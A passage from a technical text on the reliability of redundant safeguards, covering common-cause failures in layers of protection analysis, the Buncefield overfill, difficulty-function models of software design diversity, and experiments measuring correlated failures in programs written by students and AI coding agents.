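Safeguards that share no equipment can still depend on the same people. Dowell and Massello (2026) consider independence fairly well understood across companies, but list three main errors: counting control and safety systems too many times, misjudging which parts belong to an initiating event or a layer, and crediting people more than once in a scenario. Bridges and colleagues advise analysts to credit any work group, such as an operating shift or a maintenance team, only once per scenario. A second alarm response by a different operator on the same shift is usually not independent of the first, because both operators may be dealing with the same emergency or have misunderstood the same handover.

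Maintenance can disable several layers in one visit. A crew can miscalibrate redundant sensors, or disconnect several devices with one bypass switch and forget to restore them. The Process Improvement Institute, a consultancy, gives the example of a valve that serves both the control system and the SIS. If a crew has locked the valve open for a test, such as with a nut on the stem, neither system can close it.

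Bridges and colleagues object that the usual SIL calculation covers only the instruments and omits these errors. An SIS might have a calculated PFD of 0.0005, which is SIL 3. If crews leave it in bypass 1% of the time, its real PFD is about 0.0105, which is SIL 1. Doubling the sensors and valves would not reduce the time it spends in bypass.

They conclude that no calculated risk below 10⁻⁴ a year can be supported, because errors by the same operators and maintenance staff will probably outweigh everything else at that level. The compressor's target is a thousand times lower. They support this limit by comparing the predicted risk of a meltdown at nuclear power plants, one in a million per reactor-year, with a record of five published meltdowns in about 9,000 reactor-years, or eight including three unpublished ones. The recorded rate is roughly a thousand times the predicted one. The comparison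 is crude because it pools reactors of many designs and countries, and using it to set a limit for chemical plants is a judgement. Their reason for distrusting the product of many factors is stronger. Errors in the individual factors will not cancel out, because the same management maintains all the equipment and trains all the staff.

### The fire at Buncefield

On 11 December 2005, petrol overflowed from a storage tank at the Buncefield depot north of London. The tank had a gauge for monitoring and a separate switch for emergencies, and neither worked. *Buncefield*, by the COMAH Competent Authority (the UK regulators for major accident hazards), is the official account of the causes.

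Tank 912 was filling from a pipeline overnight. At 03:05 the gauge stuck, and the level on the control room screen stopped rising. Three alarms were set at increasing levels, but all used the gauge's reading, so none sounded. The supervisors relied on the alarms to tell them when to act. In a LOPA, the gauge, the alarms and the supervisors' response would have received no credit in this event, because the gauge had failed and the other two depended on it.

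That left the independent high-level switch, which had its own sensor and should have closed the valves on the incoming pipelines. Technicians tested it by raising a lever, and a padlock was meant to keep the lever horizontal afterwards. Without the padlock, the lever could drop to a position that disabled the switch. That position was useful only in tanks where the switch had to detect low levels. The manufacturer had not explained this, and the contractor's staff apparently thought the padlock was to prevent tampering, so they left it off. Petrol began to spill at 05:37. The vapour exploded just after 06:01, after more than 250,000 litres had escaped. Over 40 people were injured, but nobody died.

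The stuck gauge and the missing padlock were different faults, and neither caused the other, but both occurred within the same organisation. The same contractor, Motherwell Control Systems, had installed the switch and maintained the gauge. The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August, a rate of about 50 a year, but the supervisors did not log every failure and the operations manager did not know how frequent they were. The site had also kept Tank 912 in use for about three months in 2004 with a switch it knew was broken, and a neighbouring tank for at least nine months with no switch at all. The COMAH Competent Authority observes that the problems with each device increased the dependence on the other, but nobody in management examined the two together.

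The gauging system could have revealed its own fault. According to a paper published by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, it could raise an alarm when the measured level didn't match the intended movement of fuel. Apparently nobody had set this function up correctly for Tank 912 that night.

UKOPA (2008), the British association of pipeline operators, records that investigators later recommended automatic overfill protection that is "physically and electrically separate" from the gauging system. The switch on Tank 912 already had its own sensor, but it failed the auditability criterion because nobody checked after each periodic test that it could still work. The courts convicted five companies, and HSE's *Buncefield response* puts their fines and costs at almost £10 million.

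Fuel companies then carried out LOPAs of their own tanks, and the regulator's laboratory reviewed a sample. Chambers, Wilday and Turner (2009), in *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill*, examined seven in detail and found that some treated dependencies inconsistently. Some analysts had also divided an initiating event into several small errors and multiplied their probabilities as if they were independent. Suppose a tank overflows only if an operator misjudges the free space and then misses two level checks. If each of the three errors has a probability of 0.1 and they are independent, the probability of an overflow is 0.001. If an operator who misses the first check has a 0.5 probability of missing the second, the probability of an overflow is 0.005.

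At one site in the review, operators watched gauges at the tanks while a ship unloaded, and a separate alarm alerted staff on the jetty. The two safeguards relied on different sensors and people. But the jetty staff responded to the alarm by contacting the ship and the site, and shutting the valves at the site could depend on the same operators who had missed the rising level.

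## Why separately written programs fail on the same inputs

Two controllers that run the same program share its faults, so an owner might ask two teams to write the program separately, an approach engineers call design diversity. If either controller can shut off the vessel's feed, dangerous pressure gets past them only when both programs fail on the same demand. According to *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001), early advocates of the approach seem to have assumed that teams who never communicated would write programs that failed independently. Two models from the 1980s explain why that doesn't follow.

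### The difficulty function

A software fault is systematic, so a program that mishandles an input will do so every time that input recurs. Its failure is still a matter of probability because nobody knows which input will come next. For a protection system, each input is a demand, including how temperatures, pressures and flows change during the demand. A program's PFD is the total probability of the demands it mishandles. The same program can therefore have a different PFD at another plant, where other demands are common.

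Chance also affects which faults a program contains, because the same team might have written a different program. The difficulty function, θ(x), is the probability that a program from a given development process fails on input x. If 1,000 teams worked in the same way and 100 of their programs failed on a sudden pressure rise during a sensor restart, the difficulty of that input would be about 0.1. A slow, steady rise might have a difficulty close to zero. Difficulty also depends on the development process, since different tools or test methods leave different faults.

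Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, introduced this function as the "intensity of coincident errors". They assumed ideal conditions, in which each version is a random draw from all the programs the process could produce and neither team influences the other.

### The variance that multiplication leaves out

On a particular input x, each version fails with probability θ(x), and the failure of one does not change the probability for the other. Both therefore fail with probability θ(x)². The joint PFD is the average of this square over all inputs, weighted by how often each occurs. With E for the average and Var for the variance:

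P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

E[θ] is the average PFD of one version, so (E[θ])² is what an analyst gets by multiplying two PFDs. The variance measures how much difficulty differs between inputs, and it is zero only if every input that can occur is equally difficult. Otherwise, two versions fail together more often, on average, than this product implies.

Suppose 90% of inputs are easy and 10% are hard.

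| | Easy inputs | Hard inputs | All inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of inputs | 90% | 10% | 100% |
| One version fails | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.0109 |
| Both versions fail | 0.000001 | 0.01 | 0.0010 |

Multiplying the overall PFDs gives 0.0109² = 0.00012. The true joint rate is 0.0010, about eight times higher. The difference between the two is the variance, 0.00088.

The excess arises because one version's failure is evidence that the input was hard. Before either version runs, the chance of a hard input is 10%. After the first version fails, the chance is 92%, since hard inputs account for 0.01 of the total failure probability of 0.0109. The second version then fails with a probability of about 0.092 instead of 0.0109.

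Better programming does not necessarily narrow the gap. If the teams improved enough to cut difficulty by a factor of 100 on every input, the average PFD would be 0.000109 and the joint rate about 0.0000001, still more than eight times the product of the two programs' averages. The programs fail independently if and only if difficulty is the same on every input. As Eckhardt and Lee stress, low difficulty is not enough.

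The gap also widens with each added version, because each extra version still fails one time in ten on a hard input. With three versions, any one of which can shut off the feed, the probability that all three fail is 0.0001, which is 77 times the prediction under independence.

Eckhardt and Lee studied majority voting, in which the system fails if most of its versions fail. In one of their examples, no version fails on about 99% of inputs, and between 1% and 10% of versions fail on each remaining input. The versions' average probability of failure on demand is 0.0002. If versions failed independently, five would be enough to bring the system's failure probability below one in a billion, but in their model it takes 17. If more than half of all possible versions fail on a particular input, adding versions makes a wrong majority on that input more likely.

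Experiments have found that separately written programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. Most recently, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) reported 429 joint failures where independence predicted about 115.

### Two development methods

Eckhardt and Lee's teams all work in the same way. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let them use different methods, such as different programming languages or test procedures. Each method has its own difficulty function, θA or θB, and a covariance replaces the variance:

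P(both fail) = E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other. If those inputs tend to be easy for the other method, the covariance is negative, and the two versions fail together less often than independent versions would.

Suppose method B also finds 10% of inputs hard, with the same failure probabilities as method A, but none of them are hard for A. On 20% of inputs, one version then fails with probability 0.1 and the other with probability 0.001. On the remaining 80%, both fail with probability 0.001. The joint rate is:

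0.2 × 0.1 × 0.001 + 0.8 × 0.001² = 0.00002

That is just over a sixth of the 0.00012 expected under independence, even though each version fails as often as before. The benefit quickly disappears if some inputs are hard for more than one version.

| Share of A's hard inputs that are also hard for B | Joint failure rate | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.00002 | 0.2 times |
| 10% | 0.00012 | Equal |
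| 20% | 0.00022 | 1.8 times |
| 50% | 0.00051 | 4.3 times |
| 100% | 0.0010 | 8.4 times |

Because 10% of all inputs are hard for B, chance alone would produce an overlap of 10%. To do better than independence, the methods must have a smaller overlap. Littlewood and colleagues see no way at present to justify assuming this for a real system. They do expect any two methods to differ somewhat, so Eckhardt and Lee's result is the pessimistic extreme.

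A different method can still be a bad choice if it produces worse programs. Suppose method B's versions fail with probability 0.2 on every input. Because their difficulty is constant, its covariance with method A's is zero, and a version from A fails independently of a version from B. But the probability that both fail on the same input is 0.0109 × 0.2 = 0.0022, twice the rate for two versions from method A.

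Littlewood and Miller found that, other things being equal, designers should spread the versions as evenly as possible over the available methods when any one version is enough to act. For example, if designers build five versions using methods A, B and C, a 2-2-1 split is better than a 3-1-1 split.

They found no such simple rule for 2oo3 voting, where diversity can increase the PFD. Suppose three separate groups of inputs each make up 1% of the total. Versions from methods A and B always fail on the first group, those from B and C on the second, and those from A and C on the third. Each version has a PFD of 0.02, but a vote among one version from each method fails on all three groups, so its PFD is 0.03. A vote among three versions from method A would have a PFD of 0.02.

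Giving the programs different measurements does not guarantee independence either. In *A note on reliability estimation of functionally diverse systems*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (1999) consider a protection system in which one program reads pressure and the other reads temperature. In a vessel where a runaway reaction raises both, an extreme pressure usually comes with an extreme temperature. If extreme readings are hard for both programs, the covariance is positive. Littlewood and colleagues still consider using different measurements good practice, but not enough to justify multiplying the PFDs.

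The equation also applies when the second program checks the first instead of doing the same job. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) uses one difficulty function for the chance that a builder introduces a flaw and another for the chance that a verifier misses it. If both chances rise with the same underlying difficulty, the covariance cannot be negative.

### Three claims about independence

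Independent development means that the teams worked without contact and without seeing each other's designs. A project manager can document this, although the separation is seldom complete. If one team finds an error in the common specification, for example, the manager has to send a correction to both. Keeping teams apart also has a drawback. Littlewood and colleagues report that Boeing decided against diverse software for its 777 aircraft because it would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, which is an important defence against mistakes in the requirements.

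Two versions fail independently given the input if, on any particular input, the failure of one does not change the probability that the other fails. Eckhardt and Lee assume that independent development achieves this. A mistaken correction sent to both teams could undermine this independence, because both programs might then fail on the inputs it affects.

To multiply PFDs, an owner needs to show that the versions fail independently over the whole range of inputs, weighted by how often each input occurs. Neither independent development nor independent failure on each given input establishes this. In the example with easy and hard inputs, the teams work independently and the versions fail independently on each input, but the joint failure rate is still eight times the product of their individual failure rates.

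This limits what a designer can show when combining two SC 2 elements to claim SC 3. Different equipment and separate maintenance procedures are evidence about how people built and maintain the elements, but they do not show how often both will fail on the same demand.

### What the theory leaves unmeasured

Estimating θ(x) requires running many programs from the same development process on x, but a real project pays for only two or three. The variance and covariance are therefore unknown for any new system, so the models can explain why versions fail together but can't predict how often a particular pair will.

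Even perfect knowledge of θ would give only the average joint PFD over all the pairs the teams might have written, not the joint PFD of the particular pair an owner has bought. Littlewood and colleagues illustrate the model with four possible programs and five possible demands. The average joint PFD is 0.0037, compared with 0.000034 under independence. But by their figures, 42% of pairs never fail on the same demand, while in 36% both programs fail on exactly the same demands, with a joint PFD of 0.0085.

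The owner can test the pair as a single system, but this takes far more evidence than testing each version alone. To show with 99% confidence that a PFD is no higher than 0.0001, a system must handle about 46,000 realistic demands without a failure. If the owner could assume the versions fail independently, it would be enough to show that each has a PFD of at most 0.01. That takes about 460 demands, so the assumption replaces about 99% of the testing.

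Testers can partly account for differences in difficulty by sorting demands into recognisable classes, such as startup and normal operation, and measuring each version's failure rate in each class. They then multiply the two rates within each class and average the results. If the hard inputs in the example formed such a class, this would give the correct joint rate of 0.0010. Littlewood and colleagues treat the result as the lowest joint PFD an owner may claim, because difficulty probably still varies within each class and makes the true figure higher.

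*The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how testing makes each version more reliable but may make the versions less diverse. Suppose testing in the example removes every fault that affects easy inputs. Each version's PFD falls from 0.0109 to 0.01, but the probability that both fail together stays at 0.0010, so the second version now fails in 10% of the cases where the first does, up from 9.2%.

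### Why β is no substitute

The formula for redundant hardware covers only hardware failures, so that 9.2% does not belong in it, even though it looks like a β. The draft of IEC's checklist method warns against using the method's β for an overall failure rate that includes software.

A β calculated from software failures would not be a stable property of the pair. The shared fraction equals E[θ²]/E[θ], so it changes whenever the inputs or the development process change. For several changes to the example, the table compares the true joint rate with the rate a designer would calculate by keeping β at 9.2%.

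| Change | True shared fraction | True joint rate | Joint rate with β fixed at 9.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.2% | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |
| Hard inputs fall from 10% to 1% of the total | 5.1% | 0.00010 | 0.00018 |
| Difficulty halves on every input | 4.6% | 0.00025 | 0.00050 |
| Difficulty of hard inputs rises from 0.1 to 0.5 | 49% | 0.025 | 0.0047 |

In the last row, the fixed β makes the pair look five times safer than it is. With a third version added, the plain beta-factor model instead overstates the joint failure rate, leaving it at about 0.0010, whereas the difficulty model gives 0.0001.

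Eckhardt and Lee had already doubted that a single correlation coefficient could represent how joint failures vary with the input. β also can't describe two methods whose hard inputs do not overlap, because its lowest value, zero, means independence, and these methods fail together less often than independent ones would.

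## Experiments with programs written separately by people and by AI agents

N-version programming, which Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed in 1978, runs several separately written programs on the same input and takes the majority answer. By the mid-1980s, engineers were running pairs of separately written programs in the slat and flap controls of the Airbus A310 and in Swedish railway signalling. The reliability argument depended on the programs failing independently, but in earlier experiments researchers had either assumed this or been unable to test it.

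### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported the first direct test of this assumption. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a Pascal program for part of an anti-missile system. The program reads up to 100 radar points and checks 15 geometric conditions, such as whether some of the points fit inside a circle of a given radius. It uses the results to decide whether to launch an interceptor. Another team had already used the specification in an experiment, so Knight and Leveson could correct its ambiguities before the students started. They told the students not to discuss the project with each other.

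Each student received 15 worked examples for debugging, and the finished program then had to pass 200 random test cases. Knight and Leveson generated a different 200 for each program, because using the same cases for every program would have removed the same faults from all of them. They then ran the 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly checked reference program. A program failed on an input if any of its 241 results was wrong, although only one, the launch decision, was an actual output.

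Individually, the programs were good. Six never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1%. The test of independence starts from these measured failure rates. If program i fails with probability pᵢ and the programs fail independently, then:

- P₀, the probability that none fails on a given input, is the product of all the (1 − pᵢ)
- P₁, the probability that exactly one fails, is the sum over all programs of pᵢ × P₀/(1 − pᵢ)
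- the probability that two or more fail is 1 − P₀ − P₁

*Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a post on the software engineering blog Shape of Code, gives 127 as the number of joint failures expected in a million inputs if the programs failed independently. Knight and Leveson observed 1,255, including two inputs on which eight programs failed. The standard deviation under independence would be about 11, so their count was about 100 standard deviations above the expected 127. Rejecting independence at the 99% level required a difference of 2.33 standard deviations.

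The coincident-failure ratio, ρ, is the number of observed joint failures divided by the number expected under independence. It is 9.9 here, but some pairs of programs had far higher ratios. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program also failed on all of them. The expected number of joint failures for that pair under independence is 0.3.

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, about half of which involved two or more programs. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the specification required. More than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. This fault made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, but the first failed whenever the second did.

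Programs can also fail together because of different mistakes. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) found that apparently unrelated errors made programs fail on the same inputs, because some special cases cause trouble in several parts of the solution. The difficulty function describes this effect. An engineer therefore can't establish that two programs fail independently by showing that they have no fault in common.

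### The critics and the reply

Avizienis and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, argued that a stricter development process would have prevented most of the faults. They objected that the programs were small class exercises, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that the experiment lacked proper rules for keeping programmers apart. They also claimed that their own experiments at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) had given different results.

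In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that they had followed Avizienis's published method. The students had tested their own programs before the 200 cases. Their average failure rate was 0.0007, far lower than the 0.27 in one of the UCLA experiments, though Knight and Leveson conceded that the UCLA test inputs may have been unusually hard. They also argued that the latest UCLA study had not tested independence, because it counted identical faults instead of joint failures, and that its 64-page specification prescribed algorithms and data structures, which left the programmers less room to differ.

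The strongest part of the reply is a second experiment, in which a NASA team that included Kelly collected the same kind of data on 20 programs from four universities, developed with a method close to UCLA's, and also rejected independence. The reply doesn't rule out an effect of the development process, since nobody had compared two processes on the same problem. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2005 experiment by Cai, Lyu and Vouk in which better training, a stable specification and a cleaner protocol greatly reduced joint failures.

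Both sides agreed that voting could help. In the 1986 experiment, the average failure rate fell from 0.0007 for one program to 0.00004 for three voting together, about an 18-fold improvement. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, the rate for three would have been about 0.000001, an improvement of more than 600-fold. An owner who multiplied the individual failure rates would have been right to expect a benefit, but would have overstated it by a factor of almost 40. Voting among NASA's programs cut the failure rate 30-fold, from 0.006 to 0.0002.

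### The same specification given to AI agents

N-version programming was rare because it meant paying several programming teams. Coding agents, language models with software that lets them write, run and correct code, have made extra versions cheap. Ron and colleagues gave the 1986 specification to five agent systems (Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Gemini and OpenCode), which ran 23 models in total. Each model wrote the program once in Pascal, once in Python and once in Rust.

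Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200-case acceptance test. Twelve of the others never produced the required file, five crashed, and four gave wrong results. On the million inputs, 27 of the 48 programs never failed, and the worst failed 10,469 times. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected if they failed independently.

That makes ρ 3.7, well below the 9.9 of 1986, but the comparison makes the agents' programs look more independent than they are, because the worst program's failures account for about 85 of the 115 coincidences expected under independence. Without that program, the expected number would fall to about 30 and the observed number would hardly change, so ρ would be about 14. Within single languages, ρ ranges from 17 for Python to 155 for Pascal.

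Each language has the same number of joint failures within it, 419, which points to one shared fault. The published totals fit exactly if 18 of the 48 programs fail on the same 419 inputs and two others share ten more. The main fault concerns two of the 15 conditions, which test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points. If the points form a long, flat triangle, a smaller circle contains them, so the program wrongly reports that they don't fit. A program that fails on 419 inputs in a million has a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests.

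Ron and colleagues attribute most of the faults to weaknesses in the specification. That is true of two other conditions, which don't specify how to measure an angle. Comparing an angle with a threshold just below 180 degrees, or its complement with one just above, gives different answers at limited precision, much as the cosines did in 1986. The explanation doesn't fit the circle fault, because the requirement is difficult but clear, and programs from several vendors' models contained the same geometric mistake.

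Ron and colleagues then formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and let each group vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. Voting removed almost every failure except those from the fault shared by 18 programs. Any group with at least two of those programs still failed on all 419 inputs that triggered the fault. Increasing the group size would reduce failures slowly. If 18 programs share the fault, groups of five would average about 111 failures.

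The dependence is clearer for a pair that fails only when both programs fail, such as two controllers, either of which can shut off the feed. On the same interpretation of the totals, an average pair fails on about 57 inputs in a million, compared with 0.1 in a million if the programs failed independently.

Ron and colleagues call their results the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with agents is useful. The average result supports this claim, but none of the 11 admitted programs from Codex failed. A developer who had known that beforehand would have gained nothing by adding two programs from other sources to a Codex program. Voting is most useful when developers don't know which program is best, and the acceptance test could not identify it.

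### How much of the possible gain voting achieved

One specification may make a particular mistake unusually easy, so it is useful to test many problems. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, used 224 programming contest problems, chosen to be neither too easy nor too hard for the models. Twelve models wrote solutions in Python, C++, Java, C and Rust from three kinds of prompt: a plain request, one that asked for step-by-step reasoning, and one that asked for an unconventional solution. Nogueira and colleagues discarded the 41% of solutions that failed any of three basic tests.

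Each problem had 10 ordinary tests and about 20 tests of edge cases, such as the largest permitted input. If one program fails Fᵢ of T tests and another fails Fⱼ, they should both fail FᵢFⱼ/T of the tests by chance. Shared failures exceeded this number by a statistically significant margin for 66% of pairs on ordinary tests and 72% on edge cases.

Voting among three programs raised the share of problems solved completely from 0.88 to 0.90, and voting among five raised it to 0.91. These small gains could mean that the programs share faults, or just that good programs leave little to correct. To separate the two, Nogueira and colleagues calculate redundancy effectiveness, the fraction of the gain available under independence that voting achieves:

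effectiveness = (R_vote − R_single) / (R_ind − R_single)

R_single is the average success of the group's members working alone, where success means passing every test for the problem. R_vote is the group's success when it votes. R_ind is calculated from each program's failure rate, Fᵢ/T, which gives the probability that a majority passes one test if failures are independent. That probability is then raised to the power T, because the majority must pass all T tests.

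Suppose each of three programs fails one of 30 tests. No program passes every test, so R_single is 0. If failures were independent, a majority would pass a given test with probability 0.9967 and all 30 tests with probability 0.9967³⁰, or about 0.91. R_vote is 1 if the programs fail on different tests, because the vote corrects every error, and 0 if any two fail on the same test. The effectiveness for many groups is the sum of their gains divided by the sum of their available gains. If voting succeeds in four of ten such groups, the effectiveness is 4/9.1, or about 0.44.

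Nogueira and colleagues found about the same, 0.43 for groups of three and 0.44 for groups of five. When one model wrote all the programs, the figures were 0.27 and 0.24.

The calculation assumes that every test is equally hard, which Nogueira and colleagues list as a limitation. It is still the right baseline for crediting safeguards, because an analyst who multiplies two overall failure rates makes the same assumption.

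Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 faulty programs. For one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying fault. They relied on overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, and ignored how the values were arranged on it. Two programs that rarely fail the same tests can therefore still share a mistake, and other inputs might make both fail at once.

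### What each kind of variation contributed

The table roughly compares ways to make programs differ, using results from the two 2026 experiments. For Ron and colleagues, it shows the share of pairs that failed on exactly the same inputs, among pairs in which both programs had failures, so lower is better. For Nogueira and colleagues, it shows how effective voting among three programs was, so higher is better.

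| What varies | Identical failures: same / different | Effectiveness: same / different |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Not tested | 0.41 / 0.44 |
| Language | 63% / 55% | 0.37 / 0.44 |
| Agent system | 65% / 55% | Not tested |
| Model | Not reported | 0.27 / 0.44 |

Changing the prompt barely helped, even when the new prompt asked for an unconventional solution. Changing the model helped most, mainly because programs from the same model are so alike. The agent system only approximates the vendor, since Google's models ran in both Gemini and OpenCode. More than half of the pairs from different systems still failed on exactly the same inputs, so a difference in vendor is weak evidence of different faults.

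The choice of models matters more than their number. On the contest problems, OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had the least correlated failures of any pair, and groups of five drawn from the two reached an effectiveness of 0.69. But the most reliable combination, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1 mini, solved fewer problems (97%) than GPT-OSS alone (98%), because the second model's errors slightly outweighed the benefit of its diversity.

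Almeida and colleagues found that programming language had a much larger effect. They studied pairs of programs in which one working program is enough, using three contest problems, programs from 14 AI models, and thousands of programs people wrote before language models were common. They divided the average PFD of a single program by the average PFD of a pair. If failures were independent, this ratio would equal one divided by the single-program PFD. On one problem, at a single-program PFD of 0.00005, that would be 20,000. The ratio was about 4,800 for pairs of AI programs drawn from all languages, and 44,000 for pairs with one program in C++ and one in Java.

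Doing twice as well as independence predicts is possible in theory, but these ratios are not robust. To reach such low PFDs, Almeida and colleagues discarded the less reliable programs, which left pools of mostly perfect programs and a few faulty ones. They warn that a single remaining fault can then dominate the result and inflate the gain. The choice of language should also matter more for some faults than for others. For example, a number too large for a C++ integer causes no trouble in Python, but a program that uses the wrong circle is faulty in any language.

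Pairing a human program with an AI program is more promising. On the same problem, when single programs had a PFD of 0.0001, human pairs reduced it 168-fold, AI pairs 3,300-fold and mixed pairs 6,300-fold, compared with 10,000-fold under independence. About 43% of the human programs failed on each of 3,725 inputs, but only 2.5% of programs from commercial models did. Different inputs were thus hard for people and for models, and a second development method helps most when this is the case. The advantage depends on the problem. On another, when single programs had a PFD of 0.00001, mixed pairs reduced it only 407-fold, compared with 100,000-fold under independence.

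A designer therefore has good reason to expect a second program by a different author to help, particularly if that author finds different inputs difficult. But none of these experiments supports multiplying the two programs' PFDs.

### How far the programs represent safety software

The 1986 programs were between 327 and 1,004 lines long. Knight and Leveson considered this length realistic because few projects could afford to duplicate more than their most critical functions. They estimated that a million unusual radar events would correspond to about 20 years of operation. Most of their programmers had less than a year of experience outside their degrees, but the most experienced real-time programmer also made several of the common mistakes.

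Contest problems are further from plant control, because each program reads one input, prints an answer and stops, whereas a controller runs for years with changing sensor readings, timing limits and occasional maintenance. Models may also have seen similar problems in training. Nogueira and colleagues argue that contests are nevertheless a best case for independence, because the problems are clear and self-contained, so programs for real systems should be no more independent. This is plausible but untested. A real project can also deliberately choose different algorithms, which none of the agents in these experiments were told to do.

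Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify the independence assumption for software that must be extremely reliable. If two programs each have a PFD of 0.0001, independence implies a joint PFD of one in 100 million. Confirming that with 95% confidence would take about 300 million demands without a joint failure. The experiments with separately written programs could detect dependence because those programs failed often enough for the failures to be counted, so the values of ρ from these experiments cannot be applied to more reliable software.

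All of these experiments also test programs against their specifications, so two programs that share the mistaken 20-bar shutdown limit described earlier would pass every test. The measured joint failures exclude such shared mistakes, and writing a second program from the same specification cannot correct them.

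## Using a second safeguard that works on a different principle

An owner can sometimes earn credit for a second safeguard by making it very simple, which avoids the difficult task of showing that two complex programs fail independently. The vessel described earlier already has both an electronic trip (the SIS) and a spring-loaded relief valve. A programming error, a power cut or a sensor that reads low can't disable the relief valve.

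Some causes can still disable both safeguards. If the design team believes the vessel can withstand 25 bar when it bursts at 18, it will set both the trip and the relief valve too high. The solids described earlier can also plug both the sensor's pipe and the relief valve. A more reliable controller would not prevent that.

### A complex channel and one that may be perfect

*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) explains how to calculate the credit for a complex channel paired with a simple one. The idea came from the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, in the early 1990s. Its primary protection system has about 100,000 lines of code, partly because it tests its own hardware and manages its redundant parts. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much software had no faults, so the requirement was a PFD of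 0.001 or lower. The secondary system is hard-wired and does far less. Either system can shut down the reactor.

An assessor might reasonably believe that the simple system has no design faults. Littlewood and Rushby call such a channel perfect, meaning that no design fault will ever make it fail at its critical task. Since the assessor can't be certain of this, they give the channel a probability of imperfection. If 1,000 teams built it by the same methods and ten of the results had a critical fault, that probability would be about 0.01.

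Let pA be the PFD of the complex channel A, and pB the probability that the simple channel B is imperfect. The system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect, because a perfect B would act. Littlewood and Rushby then assume the worst about an imperfect B, which is that it fails every time A does. This gives an upper limit:

P(both fail) ≤ pA × pB

With a PFD of 0.001 for A and a 0.01 probability that B is imperfect, the limit is 0.00001, or one failure in 100,000 demands. This excludes hardware failures, which the analyst has to add separately.

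### Why this product is legitimate

An analyst can't simply multiply the probabilities of failure on demand (PFDs) of two safeguards, A and B, because each one's chance of failing depends on the demand. If A has a PFD of 0.001 and B has a PFD of 0.01, B may fail on every demand that A fails on, since the same demands may be difficult for both. The joint PFD would then be 0.001, the same as for A alone, and B would add no protection.

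Whether B is imperfect, meaning that it contains a fault, is settled before any demand arrives. If A fails, the demand was probably a hard one, but that doesn't make it any more likely that B contains a fault. Hard demands could still make an imperfect B fail along with A, but the worst-case assumption already allows for that.

The calculation therefore needs a much stronger claim about B. A PFD of 0.01 means that B fails on average once in 100 demands, while a 0.01 probability of imperfection means that the assessor is 99% sure B will never fail. Littlewood and Rushby say that realistic random testing can support a PFD down to about 0.0001 for A. They would base the claim about B on a formal specification, a mathematical proof that the design meets it, and tests without a single failure. If the final assessment finds even one fault, B can no longer be claimed to be perfect and the owner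 has to replace the whole channel. They consider probabilities of imperfection between 0.01 and 0.0001 credible, but acknowledge that nobody has experience in assessing them.

A valid proof doesn't guarantee perfection, because the specification may be wrong. If the specification contains the mistaken 20-bar limit described earlier, engineers could prove that the trip follows it exactly, and the vessel would still burst at 18 bar.

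The result is also an average over two very different possibilities, and the owner of a particular plant doesn't know which one applies. There is a 99% chance that B is perfect, in which case design faults never defeat the pair, and a 1% chance that B is imperfect, in which case the joint PFD may be as high as 0.001.

Littlewood and Rushby see the same arrangement in aircraft, where simple monitors check complex subsystems, and in some pacemakers, where a hardware circuit backs up the firmware. A rule-based checker for AI output has a similar structure. Later work relaxes the demands on channel B. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues extend the argument to a "quasi-perfect" channel in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* examines how experience with similar earlier systems could support a claim of probable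 perfection.

### When doubts about the two numbers are linked

The product of pA and pB would be a true upper limit if the assessor knew both values. In practice the assessor has to estimate them, and one discovery may change both estimates. For example, if A fails a test, the assessor may suspect that the developers misunderstood the requirements, and would then trust B less as well.

Suppose the assessor is 90% sure that the developers understood the requirements.

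| Requirements | Probability | pA | pB | pA × pB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understood | 90% | 0.0005 | 0.005 | 0.0000025 |
| Misunderstood | 10% | 0.0055 | 0.055 | 0.0003025 |
| Average | | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.0000325 |

The averages of pA and pB are the same as before, but the average of their product is more than three times 0.00001. Most of that average comes from the 10% chance of a misunderstanding.

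Littlewood and Rushby's solution is to reserve a probability C for faults common to both channels. They assume that any such fault makes A certain to fail and B certain to be imperfect, so the limit becomes:

P(both fail) ≤ C + (1 − C) × pA × pB

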